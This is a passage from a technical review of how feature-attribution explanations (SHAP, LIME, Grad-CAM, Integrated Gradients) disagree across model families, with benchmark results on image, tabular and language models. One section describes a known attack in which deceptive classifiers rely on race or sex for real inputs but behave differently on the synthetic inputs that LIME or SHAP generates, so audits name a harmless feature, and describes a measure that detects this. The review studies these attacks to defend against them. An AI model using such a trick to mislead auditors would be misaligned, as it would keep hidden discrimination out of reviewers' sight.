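*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares four tree-based models with logistic regression, which is a linear model, on 24 tabular datasets. It uses only inputs for which all five models predicted the same class, about 68% on average. For each of these inputs, the study calculates the rank correlation between the SHAP scores of every pair of models, which gives 93,510 comparisons. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. A further experiment added neural networks and a second linear model:

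| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share of pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

We have good reason to expect a gap between model classes. In a linear model, the SHAP score of feature j is wⱼ × (xⱼ − the average of xⱼ), where wⱼ is the feature's weight. Two applicants with the same income therefore get the same score for income, even if their other features differ. A tree-based model can treat income differently for young and old applicants, so its SHAP score for income can depend on age. More data won't remove this difference if the real relationship depends on such combinations of features.

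The differences can affect audits. On census data, logistic regression's top three features for predicting income were consistently education, sex and age, while XGBoost's were marital status, relationship and occupation. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would have a reason to investigate the logistic regression but not XGBoost, even though both models made the same prediction for every person in the comparison.

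The study's evidence that model class is the cause is weaker than it looks. Its main control trains XGBoost twice on the same data with different seeds and finds a correlation of exactly 1, against 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. The paper concludes that training randomness explains none of the gap. But the control used XGBoost's default settings, which build every tree from all the data. Caraker and colleagues note that training is then deterministic, so the seed has no effect and the control probably compared a model with an exact copy of itself. When they trained each tree on a random 80% of the rows, with the training and test data fixed, 23% of feature pairs on the tumour data swapped order in more than a tenth of comparisons.

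The main comparison also changes the explanation software along with the model, using exact SHAP for trees and sampled SHAP for logistic regression. The sampling noise was small, but the two versions can also represent a missing feature differently, which a check for noise wouldn't detect. On five of the datasets, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs shrank from 0.261 to 0.078 with LIME. But LIME fits a linear model to everything it explains, so it may hide real differences between models.

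Neural networks don't fit the pattern well either. Two neural networks agreed with each other only slightly more than a linear model and a tree-based model did (0.552 against 0.525). The paper attributes this to randomness in training and acknowledges that its theory doesn't cover it.

### The Explanation Reliability Score

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* also proposes a way to flag individual predictions whose explanations depend on the choice of model. The Explanation Reliability Score of an input x is the average rank correlation over all pairs of k models that predict the same class for it:

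R(x) = 2/(k(k − 1)) × the sum of the correlations over all pairs.

For example, R is 0.5 for three models with correlations of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. The paper suggests reporting an explanation with confidence if R is above 0.7, calling it tentative if R is between 0.5 and 0.7, and not treating any single explanation as definitive if R is below 0.5. To test these thresholds, the paper calculated R from four models and checked whether the explanation from a fifth agreed. The fifth model's explanation agreed 89.2% of the time when R was above 0.7 and 34.1% of the time when R was below 0.5. The thresholds came from the same datasets, so these rates may be lower on others.

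The score also depends on which models the tester includes. With four tree-based models and one linear one, six of the ten pairs compare two tree-based models, and the study's averages give a typical R of 0.57. Dropping the linear model raises it to 0.68 without changing any explanation. A method that ignored the models would score 1 on every input. R helps predict whether another model's explanation would agree, but it doesn't measure faithfulness.

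### Changing the architecture and the method

Disagreement between models can also depend on the explanation method. In Elangovan and Ting's chest X-ray experiment, InceptionV3 was the most stable network with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 was the most stable with Grad-CAM++. All three of their networks had an AUC, a standard measure of classification performance, of at least 0.995. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's stability was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

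Elangovan and Ting recommend architectures whose stability changes little between methods, and single out DenseNet201. Three convolutional networks and two closely related gradient methods are too few to support general advice about architecture. Their experiment also compares each network with an earlier version of itself, so it doesn't measure whether different networks get the same explanation.

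### Is disagreement a fault?

Watson and colleagues treat the inconsistency as a fault in the networks. They argue that a diagnostic model should learn the causes of a disease, and that its explanations would then stay consistent after retraining. But they also found that a middle layer differed greatly between networks trained from different seeds, while the final layers were similar. If the networks processed the images differently, their different explanations may have been accurate.

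Rawal and colleagues take the opposite view, which follows from their principle of model relativism. Suppose a bank has two equally accurate lending models and only one uses the applicant's sex. To choose between the models, the bank needs their explanations to differ. A measure that gives higher scores when explanations agree would favour a method that hid the difference between the models.

Sundararajan and colleagues' rule about identical explanations covers only models that compute exactly the same function. The income and savings models don't, so the rule doesn't require their explanations to agree. Bogaert and colleagues note that even this rule is disputed, because two different procedures can arrive at the same answers.

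*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* rejects the possibility that different models capture different aspects of the data. It argues that complementary views would differ in a more orderly way, whereas the disagreement is concentrated on certain inputs. This argument is weak. A linear model and a tree-based model should differ most where combinations of features matter, so real differences in what they capture would also be concentrated on certain inputs.

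Much of the dispute arises because people use explanations for different purposes. Caraker and colleagues distinguish explaining one model from explaining what models of that type tend to learn from the data. A lender's notice to a rejected applicant needs the first kind of explanation, while a medical researcher looking for risk factors may want the second. For the second purpose, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models. In the lending example, this would give income and savings about equal credit, which is a fair summary of the data but wrong for both f and g. The averages can also take many models to become stable. On the tumour data, averages of 25 models still ranked perimeter and area in opposite orders about 30% of the time.

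The word "faithfulness" has two meanings in this literature. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) uses it for how closely an explanation matches the true relationships in the data. Li generated credit scores from a known formula in which credit utilisation matters slightly more than delinquencies, with average effects of 25 and 24. The SHAP scores of a convolutional network trained on these data rank delinquencies first, at 25.4, and utilisation second, at 22.6. By Li's definition, this explanation gets the order wrong. If the network learned to rely more on delinquencies, the explanation is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because it matches how the network makes its predictions.

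An applicant might still object that a different random seed would have produced a different reason. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set of equally accurate models. This objection is a reason to question how the lender chose its model, but it doesn't make the explanation inaccurate.

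### Checking disagreements against the models' behaviour

Spieker and colleagues examined whether disagreements between explanations reflect real differences between models. If they do, and SHAP ranks income first for one model and savings first for another, each model should respond more strongly than the other to a change in its own top feature. They tested this on 50 inputs from each of two datasets, using 16 equally accurate tree-based models for house prices and 27 for wine quality.

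SHAP gave two models different top features in 10% of comparisons on the housing data and 12% on the wine data. The models' responses didn't match the explanations in 76% of these cases for housing and 66% for wine. The test has one condition for each model, and if the two were independent coin flips, 75% of cases would fail. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations are often artifacts of the explanation method.

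But a mismatch doesn't prove that SHAP was wrong. The test shifts one feature by a fixed amount, while SHAP measures how much the feature's value contributes compared with leaving it out. SHAP can therefore correctly assign importance to a feature even where the output has levelled off and a small shift changes nothing. Spieker and colleagues say that a failed test calls for further analysis and isn't necessarily a failure of the explanation method.

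LIME produced far less disagreement. On the wine data, for almost every input, it ranked the same feature first in all 27 models. The experiment doesn't show whether one feature really did dominate in every model or LIME's linear approximation removed the differences.

### Explanations that hide a feature

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on deceptive models, which show how a false explanation can also score well on a measure of explanation quality. These models predict entirely from race or sex on realistic inputs but switch to a harmless feature on the unrealistic inputs that LIME or SHAP creates, so the explanation names the harmless feature. Slack and colleagues devised this attack, which leaves the predictions on real data almost unchanged.

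Rawal and colleagues wrote the correct and false explanations themselves, each naming a single feature, and scored them with AXE, PGI and PGU. PGI is the average change in output after disturbing the top feature. PGU is the change after disturbing the unimportant features, with the sign reversed here so that higher is better. In each cell below, the first score is for the correct explanation and the second is for the false one.

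| Dataset and target of the attack | PGI | PGU, sign reversed | AXE |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, LIME | 0.032 / 0.148 | −0.486 / −0.536 | 1.000 / 0.680 |
| COMPAS, SHAP | 0.006 / 0.035 | −0.091 / −0.077 | 0.968 / 0.761 |
| Communities and Crime, LIME | 0.103 / 0 | −0.479 / −0.460 | 1.000 / 0.765 |

COMPAS contains criminal justice records, and these rows are three of the ten set-ups. PGI failed in three of the ten, and PGU in seven. Both measures perturb the inputs, so the attack can fool them the same way it fools LIME and SHAP, whereas AXE uses only real inputs.

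The test suits AXE unusually well, because the models rely on a single feature that almost completely predicts their outputs. All the models rely on the protected attribute for real inputs, so the experiment shows that AXE can detect a shared mechanism, but not that it can distinguish two equally accurate models with different mechanisms.

AXE can't distinguish two models that give identical outputs on the dataset. It uses only the data, the outputs and the explanation, so any explanation gets the same score for both models. The income and savings models, whose outputs are nearly identical, come close to this case. Rawal and colleagues claim only that AXE can distinguish models that make different predictions.

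### What agreement says about faithfulness

Suppose a tester compares the explanations of two equally accurate models. What the comparison means depends on whether the models really use the same features:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Models use the same features | Both are right, or both are wrong in the same way | At least one is wrong |
| Models use different features | At least one is wrong | Both may be right |

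A tester can't use agreement to score faithfulness without knowing which row applies. LIME's agreement on the wine data could belong in either row, and so could the disagreement between the CamemBERT models.

Agreement is more informative when the tester has independent evidence about the features. If every type of model becomes much less accurate when retrained without income, income carries information that the other features can't replace. Any accurate model must then use it, and explanations that agree that income matters are probably right. If accuracy stays the same because savings can take income's place, this agreement is much weaker evidence.

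To find out which feature a particular model uses, the tester needs inputs on which income and savings differ. One applicant with a high income and no savings would be enough to distinguish f from g. A real applicant would be better evidence than an invented one, since a deceptive model might treat the invented one differently.

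## Benchmarks across image and tabular model families

Several benchmarks run the same explanation methods on many image or tabular models and compare the rankings. They use indirect scores, such as those based on deletion tests or object outlines, and the top-ranked method often depends on the score as well as the model.

### Three benchmarks from 2023 and 2024

In *M4* (2023), Li, Du and colleagues tested six explanation methods on five convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five text classifiers. They scored the image explanations with five measures on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, standardised each measure within each network and added up the results. The best method differed even between closely related networks. Grad-CAM had the highest total on ResNet-50, while Integrated Gradients had the highest on the larger ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. On the vision transformers, BT,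 which approximates the calculations inside a transformer, usually scored highest. SmoothGrad was a poor choice for the text classifiers, possibly because it is hard to decide how much noise to add to a word.

These totals can depend on tiny differences. For one of the five measures, Li and colleagues trained networks to rely on painted patches, so a correct explanation had to mark the patch. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored 1.000, 0.999 and 0.998. Standardising the scores gives this 0.002 gap as much weight as the gaps on the other measures. Without the patch test, SmoothGrad would replace Grad-CAM in first place on ResNet-50.

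Another measure compares each explanation with the average explanation across all models. A method that ignored the model would get a perfect score.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, measured ranking transfer more directly. Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, covers eight methods, six convolutional architectures and four image datasets. It removes pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first. Duan and colleagues tested only some combinations of architecture and dataset, but they ran three architectures on each of three datasets. They counted a rank correlation above 0.8 as strong.

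| What changed | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Order of removal | 9 | 0 |

Each dataset had its own trained networks, so changing the dataset also changed the model. A fill that other researchers had designed to make the two removal orders agree also produced no strong correlations in the four cases tested.

The rankings changed much less within one training run. For a ResNet-18 trained on remote-sensing images, the ranking after 200 passes through the data was nearly the same as after 100 or 150. A developer who trains the same network for longer can probably keep the same explanation method, but should test again after switching to a new architecture or dataset.

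Meta-Rank also combines all 26 test cases into a single leaderboard. It chooses scores so that, for any two methods A and B,

score of A − score of B ≈ ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of cases in which A beats B. Input × gradient came first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. The gap of 0.25 between the top two corresponds to a win rate of only about 56%, so the leaderboard says little about which of them to use on a new network. The lead over DeepLIFT corresponds to about 78%. All three methods multiply a gradient or a similar quantity by the input or its distance from a baseline. Picard and colleagues' analysis suggests that filling removed pixels with zeros favours such methods, so the choice of fill may have helped them.

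Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic about transfer in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 methods and 20 measures to ordinary images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (objects represented as sets of points in space). For each kind of data, they used three datasets and three architectures, including one transformer. They report that rankings usually carried over between datasets and architectures within one kind of data. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and its relatives, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which needed different rules on transformers.

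The two benchmarks may disagree partly because Klein and colleagues used many measures, while each correlation in Meta-Rank compares rankings from single deletion tests. Averaging over measures can make rankings steadier but can also hide disagreement among the measures. For four of the methods, including DeepLIFT and input × gradient, the measures agreed significantly better than random rankings in only about 27% of cases.

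The methods' rankings depended heavily on the kind of data. On images, LIME's average rank over 11 faithfulness measures was 14.7 out of 17. On point clouds it was 5.2 out of 14, the best of any method. Klein and colleagues recommend starting with Expected Gradients, a form of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, because it was consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability. This is a reasonable summary of the image results, but on point clouds Expected Gradients had an average faithfulness rank of only 8.0 out of 14.

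### Eight image networks

Nishankar and colleagues extended the comparison to newer architectures, which differ mainly in how information moves across the image. ResNet-50 is convolutional. ViT-B/16 uses attention, which lets every patch of the image draw on every other patch. Swin-B limits attention to small windows, PVT-v2 attends to a shrunken copy of the image, and MaxViT-S combines windows with a sparse grid across the whole image. MobileViT mixes attention with convolution. EfficientViT-B1 and EfficientViT-B2 use linear attention, which takes less computation and avoids comparing every pair of patches.

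The rank correlation between these networks averaged 0.35, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.48. At that correlation, two methods keep their order on a second network roughly 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17, which means two methods keep their order about 56% of the time.

These correlations come from the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest point of a heatmap falls inside a box around the object. A stricter version measures the share of the heatmap's total score that falls inside the object's exact outline. The table compares Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and LIME with VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image.

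| Network | Grad-CAM, box | VarGrad, box | SmoothGrad, box | LIME, box | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
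| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Grad-CAM's box score falls from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2. The boxes are large enough that a random point lands inside one about 61% of the time, so 0.55 is worse than chance.

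Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and LIME have almost the same average box score, but their worst results are very different, at 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80 respectively. Someone who doesn't know which kind of network they will explain might therefore prefer LIME, even though it never comes first on a network with an attention mechanism. LIME is also slower, taking about 1.5 seconds per image compared with 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM.

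The outline test shows that the perfect box scores overstated how closely the heatmaps matched the object. On Swin-B, only about half of Grad-CAM's heatmap falls on the object. VarGrad replaces SmoothGrad as the best method on PVT-v2, and Grad-CAM's lead over VarGrad on MobileViT disappears. Averaged over the eight networks, VarGrad scores slightly higher than Grad-CAM. Nishankar and colleagues ran the outline test on only six methods, though, and LIME was not one of them.

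They suggest that linear attention causes Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT. Grad-CAM assumes that activity in one part of the final grid describes the same part of the image. Linear attention lets every position collect information from the whole image, which can spread evidence about the object across the grid. In 20 images, activity varied about half as much across EfficientViT's final grid as across Swin-B's (0.29 against 0.56, relative to the mean). But ViT-B/16 also lets every position collect information from the whole image, and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 there, so this property alone can't explain the failure. Measuring how much activity varies across the final grid in all eight networks would be a better test.

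The evidence is stronger for a failure of Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each position in the grid separately. Its weights have the form

a / (2a + b),

where a is a second derivative of the output and b is a sum involving third derivatives. If a is 1 and b is −1.9, the weight is 10. If b changes slightly to −2.1, the weight becomes −10. Nishankar and colleagues argue that attention across the whole image makes such near-cancellations more likely. They measured stability as the largest change in the heatmap after small changes to the image, where lower is better. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.18 on ViT-B/16, but 0.21 on Swin-B, where attention stays within windows. A few images account for most of the ViT-B/16 average. In a rerun on 100 images, the median was 2.0, the mean 18.1 and the worst value 523.

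### Faithfulness on the same networks

Nishankar and colleagues also calculated faithfulness correlation, which measures whether removing random groups of pixels lowers the output more when those pixels have higher scores. Every average was close to zero, between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no consistent differences between methods (p = 0.57). They conclude that, with these settings, the measure doesn't distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

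That conclusion may be too strong for individual networks. The test detects methods that rank consistently across all eight networks, so it can miss a method that is best on one and worst on another. Each average also comes from 1,000 images, so if the images are independent, the standard error is about 0.007, small enough for some of the differences within a network to be real.

The values may be low because each trial removed only 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent, which may hardly affect the output.

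A second measure, which removes pixels 448 at a time in order of their scores, produced larger differences. Plain gradients scored highest on Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT-S and EfficientViT-B2, although the peak of their map fell inside the box only 58% to 66% of the time on those networks, about as often as a random point. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S. The overall difference between methods was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055). These results are weak evidence for plain gradients, but a good reason not to use the box scores as a substitute for faithfulness.

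Nishankar and colleagues used a single random seed for the methods and measures that involve chance. They also used one public copy of each network, so a result for Swin-B might partly reflect that copy. Grad-CAM scored 0.70 on the EfficientViT network with about 9 million parameters and 0.55 on the one with about 24 million, so some of its decline might come from network size.

### Choosing the layer and smoothing the map

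Grad-CAM usually explains a network from its last spatial layer onwards, while plain gradients and Integrated Gradients go all the way back to the pixels. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, argue that this makes Grad-CAM's task much easier. They write the network as

f(x) = g(h(x)),

where h contains the earlier layers and g the later ones. An explanation of the last spatial layer covers only g. It takes the output of h as given, although h contains most of the network.

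To compare methods fairly, Rao and colleagues applied all of them at the same layers: the input, a middle layer and the final spatial layer. They mainly tested two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-152. At the same layer, the differences between some methods essentially disappeared. If a benchmark uses each method at its usual layer, a difference between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients may therefore come from the layer as much as from the method.

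Rao and colleagues also built a test that doesn't assume the network uses only the object. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and gave each one a separate final classifier that was not connected to the other three photographs. Any credit an explanation gives to those other photographs must be wrong. The score is the share of positive credit in the correct photograph, which is 1 for a perfect map and 0.25 for a uniform one. Two of the photographs show the same class, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class whether or not the classifier used it. In one example, Grad-CAM highlighted a butterfly that could not have affected the output.

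Smoothing the finished heatmap made some methods much better at locating the right photograph, but the benefit differed between architectures. LRP could beat every other method, but only with rules carefully chosen for each network.

SmoothGrad uses a different kind of smoothing, averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the evidence on it is mixed. Klein and colleagues found that it did not substantially improve faithfulness or stability. In Cai and colleagues' retraining tests, though, adding noise to Integrated Gradients gave the best results on both a convolutional network and a transformer. Nishankar and colleagues' stability score for ordinary Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main experiment but 0.27 in the rerun, which used different software and a different layer. Anyone comparing methods should therefore report the layer and the smoothing along with the method's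 name.

### Rebuilding a tabular model's predictions

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test explanations of tabular models by trying to rebuild the model's predictions from them. The test works as follows:

1. Turn the explanation into one curve per feature, showing how much each value of the feature raises or lowers the prediction.
2. For a new input, read each curve at the input's value and add the readings to the average prediction.
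3. Compare the results with the model's actual outputs on data that the explanation method hasn't seen.

Suppose a credit model predicts an average default risk of 0.20. The curves add 0.15 for two missed payments and subtract 0.05 for a high income, so the rebuilt prediction is 0.30. If the model's output for this applicant is 0.32, the explanation accounts for most of the difference from the average. The overall score is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the rebuilt predictions reproduce.

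Selbæk and Hammer compared four methods. Partial dependence sets a feature to a chosen value in every row of the data and averages the predictions. Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the effects of small changes in a feature, using only rows that already have similar values. SHAP and LIME score individual predictions, so Selbæk and Hammer averaged the scores of inputs with similar feature values to get curves.

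They used 13 real datasets, four model families and 20 random splits of each dataset into training and test data. SHAP scored 0.798, ALE 0.713, partial dependence 0.702 and LIME 0.540. When a regression rescaled each curve, LIME rose to 0.762 while SHAP rose only to 0.823. Much of LIME's problem was therefore that its effects were too small, because its local models shrink their coefficients. SHAP also came first in every model family on the rescaled scores:

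| Method | Gradient boosting | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.814 | 0.837 | 0.857 | 0.784 |
| ALE | 0.801 | 0.816 | 0.848 | 0.759 |
| Partial dependence | 0.799 | 0.816 | 0.848 | 0.756 |
| No explanation | 0.769 | 0.788 | 0.824 | 0.745 |

The last row is a control that averages the model's own predictions within each range of a feature. It rules out the averaging step as the only reason for SHAP's lead.

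Four families and 20 splits give 80 scores per method for each dataset, or 1,040 across the 13 datasets. Selbæk and Hammer average them to one value per dataset before testing for differences, because the splits share most of their rows and the families share all of them. Treating the 80 scores as independent would make the standard error about nine times too small. Even with only 13 values, SHAP beat partial dependence by a statistically significant margin and led on 12 of the 13 datasets. Partial dependence and ALE did not differ significantly.

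SHAP's advantage depends on features being correlated. Partial dependence beat SHAP on all five synthetic designs with independent features, though by only 0.005 on average. Selbæk and Hammer prove that adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible sum of single-feature effects when features are independent.

A small model shows what changes when features are correlated. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂,

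where both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The partial dependence curves are x₁ and x₂, because the product averages to zero when one feature is fixed. If the features are independent, these curves reproduce two thirds of the variance, and no other sum of single-feature curves can do better. Averaging SHAP scores gives the same curves.

Now suppose the features are always equal, so the output on real data is 2x + x². Partial dependence still gives x₁ and x₂, so it misses the squared term and R² stays at two thirds. SHAP divides the product between the features, so each of its two curves is x + (x² − 1)/2. The curves and the average output of 1 add up to exactly the model's output, so R² is 1. SHAP's curves would still be wrong for an input with different values of x₁ and x₂, but the real data contain no such input. SHAP's higher score therefore shows that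 it summarises the model better on realistic inputs.

The model family matters more when features are strongly correlated. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.85 between features, partial dependence without rescaling scored 0.885 for gradient boosting and 0.905 for random forests, but only 0.541 for neural networks and 0.623 for support vector machines. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that the gap arises because partial dependence gives the models unrealistic combinations of feature values. Tree-based models can only return values learned from the training data, while neural networks and support vector machines can produce extreme predictions. They haven't tested this explanation directly. They also left out one real dataset because partial dependence did so badly on the support vector machine that this result dominated the averages, so their results may understate how badly partial dependence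 can fail.

The rebuilding test only adds up single-feature curves, so an explanation can't score higher for describing interactions. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged an explanation, the test still ranked the intact version higher 97% of the time. Faithfulness correlation did so 98% of the time, although it had hardly separated the methods on images. On the tabular data it removed 30% of the features at a time, which supports the suspicion that the image test removed too little.

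### Pairs that share a model and pairs that don't

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* compares explanations of models that detect attacks in network traffic. The 66 pairs of explanations for each dataset mix changes of model, method and settings. Their average rank correlation was between 0.256 and 0.309 on the four datasets. Because the changes are confounded, this average can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the models.

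Pairs that share a model are easier to interpret because any disagreement must come from the methods and their settings. In the earlier example, LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.137 on one neural network. On the same dataset, modified versions of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a correlation above 0.91, also on a neural network. These two probably agree so well partly because both use the same rule to choose a real traffic record as their baseline. The study gives no separate average for pairs with different models, so it doesn't show whether changing the model adds to the disagreement.

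The modified methods are meant to avoid impossible inputs. Ordinary LIME, for example, might create a record with TCP flags for a connection that doesn't use TCP, and the model's output for such a record says little about real traffic. The modified version repairs these records before running the model. The study measured faithfulness on the neural network by replacing the highest-ranked features with their averages and correlating the scores with the change in output. These are averages over the four datasets:

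| Method | Standard settings | Modified settings |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

Changing the settings reversed the ranking of Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, even though the network stayed the same. Replacing features with averages can create impossible records, and a method that avoids such records may do badly on a test that uses them. The modified versions of Integrated Gradients and LIME are therefore not necessarily worse.

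### Best methods by model family

The table below lists the winners for each model family and measure, with ties shown together. Each winner was compared only with the other methods in its own study. "Box" and "outline" are the two ways of checking whether a heatmap matches the object.

| Models | Task | Measure | Best method | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | Total of five measures | Grad-CAM | Li and colleagues |
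| ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 | Photographs | Total of five measures | Integrated Gradients | Li and colleagues |
| Four vision transformers | Photographs | Total of five measures | Usually BT | Li and colleagues |
| Six convolutional architectures | Four image datasets | Deletion in two orders | Input × gradient | Duan and colleagues |
| Three point-cloud networks | Three-dimensional shapes | Average rank on 11 faithfulness measures | LIME | Klein and colleagues |
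| ResNet-50 | Photographs | Box; outline | Grad-CAM and VarGrad on both | Nishankar and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 and MaxViT-S | Photographs | Box; outline | Grad-CAM on both | Nishankar and colleagues |
| Swin-B | Photographs | Box; outline | Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++; Grad-CAM | Nishankar and colleagues |
| PVT-v2 | Photographs | Box; outline | SmoothGrad; VarGrad | Nishankar and colleagues |
| MobileViT | Photographs | Box; outline | Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++; Grad-CAM and VarGrad | Nishankar and colleagues |
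| EfficientViT-B1 | Photographs | Box; outline | Occlusion (covering one region at a time); VarGrad | Nishankar and colleagues |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Photographs | Box; outline | SmoothGrad and VarGrad; VarGrad | Nishankar and colleagues |
| Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT-S and EfficientViT-B2 | Photographs | Removing pixels in order of score | Plain gradients | Nishankar and colleagues |
| Gradient boosting, neural networks, random forests and support vector machines | 13 real tabular datasets | Rebuilding predictions | SHAP in every family | Selbæk and Hammer |
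| The same four families, averaged | Synthetic data with independent features | Rebuilding predictions | Partial dependence, just ahead of SHAP | Selbæk and Hammer |
| Neural network | Detecting network attacks | Replacing features with averages | SHAP with both settings | *Protocol-Aware Auditing* |

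## Benchmarks across language models and tasks

An image classifier gives one score per label, so a deletion test can track a single number. A language model writes a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and two different sequences can mean the same thing. Many studies avoid this problem by having the model answer with one word, such as "positive". For longer answers, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes sentences from the prompt, has the model write a new answer, and uses a second model to judge whether the new answer still implies a chosen sentence from the old one. It averages over three random seeds because the wording varies. The model may still repeat from memory a fact removed from the prompt, so a small change in the answer doesn't prove that the explanation picked the wrong sentences.

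Model families also divide text into tokens differently. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports that GPT-2 uses 8.1 times as many tokens per character for Hindi as for English, while the Llama models use 2.5 times as many. Two models could therefore rely on the same words and still get different token rankings. If one model splits a word with an influence of 1.0 into five tokens with 0.2 each, an unsplit word with an influence of 0.3 ranks above all five, but it would rank below the first word in a model that keeps both whole.

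### Attention and gradients on seven models

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights and gradients on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The four English tasks were judging short film reviews (SST-2), judging long ones (IMDB), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) and sorting news by topic (AG News). They kept the 20% of tokens that each method ranked highest and calculated a rescaled form of sufficiency:

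share kept = (score for those tokens − score for no text) / (score for the full text − score for no text).

For example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, compared with 0.50 for no text. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, so the share kept is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79. Basu and Chakraborty repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, which in this example is 46 of the 50, or 92%.

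They also tried replacing the other tokens with tokens from other texts instead of deleting them. In the example, this lowers the win rate to 68%. The table gives the win rates for attention, with deletion first and replacement second.

| Model | Short reviews | Long reviews | e-SNLI | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
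| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

The largest gap, 44 points, was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention looked very good under deletion and worse than random under replacement. Most gaps were much smaller. In 5 of the 28 combinations, the choice between deletion and replacement moved the win rate across 55%, the level Basu and Chakraborty treat as positive evidence of faithfulness. On long reviews, replacement gave the higher score for four of the seven models, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long text leaves the model so little to use.

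Two methods, seven models and four tasks give 56 English combinations under deletion. The explanation did worse than random in 18 of them, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. On some short reviews, Llama 3.1's gradients ranked the opening word "a" highest and the adjectives low. But half of the 18 win rates were within five points of 50%, and the 95% intervals that Basu and Chakraborty give for similar results extend about five points either way, so some of these explanations may be no worse than random.

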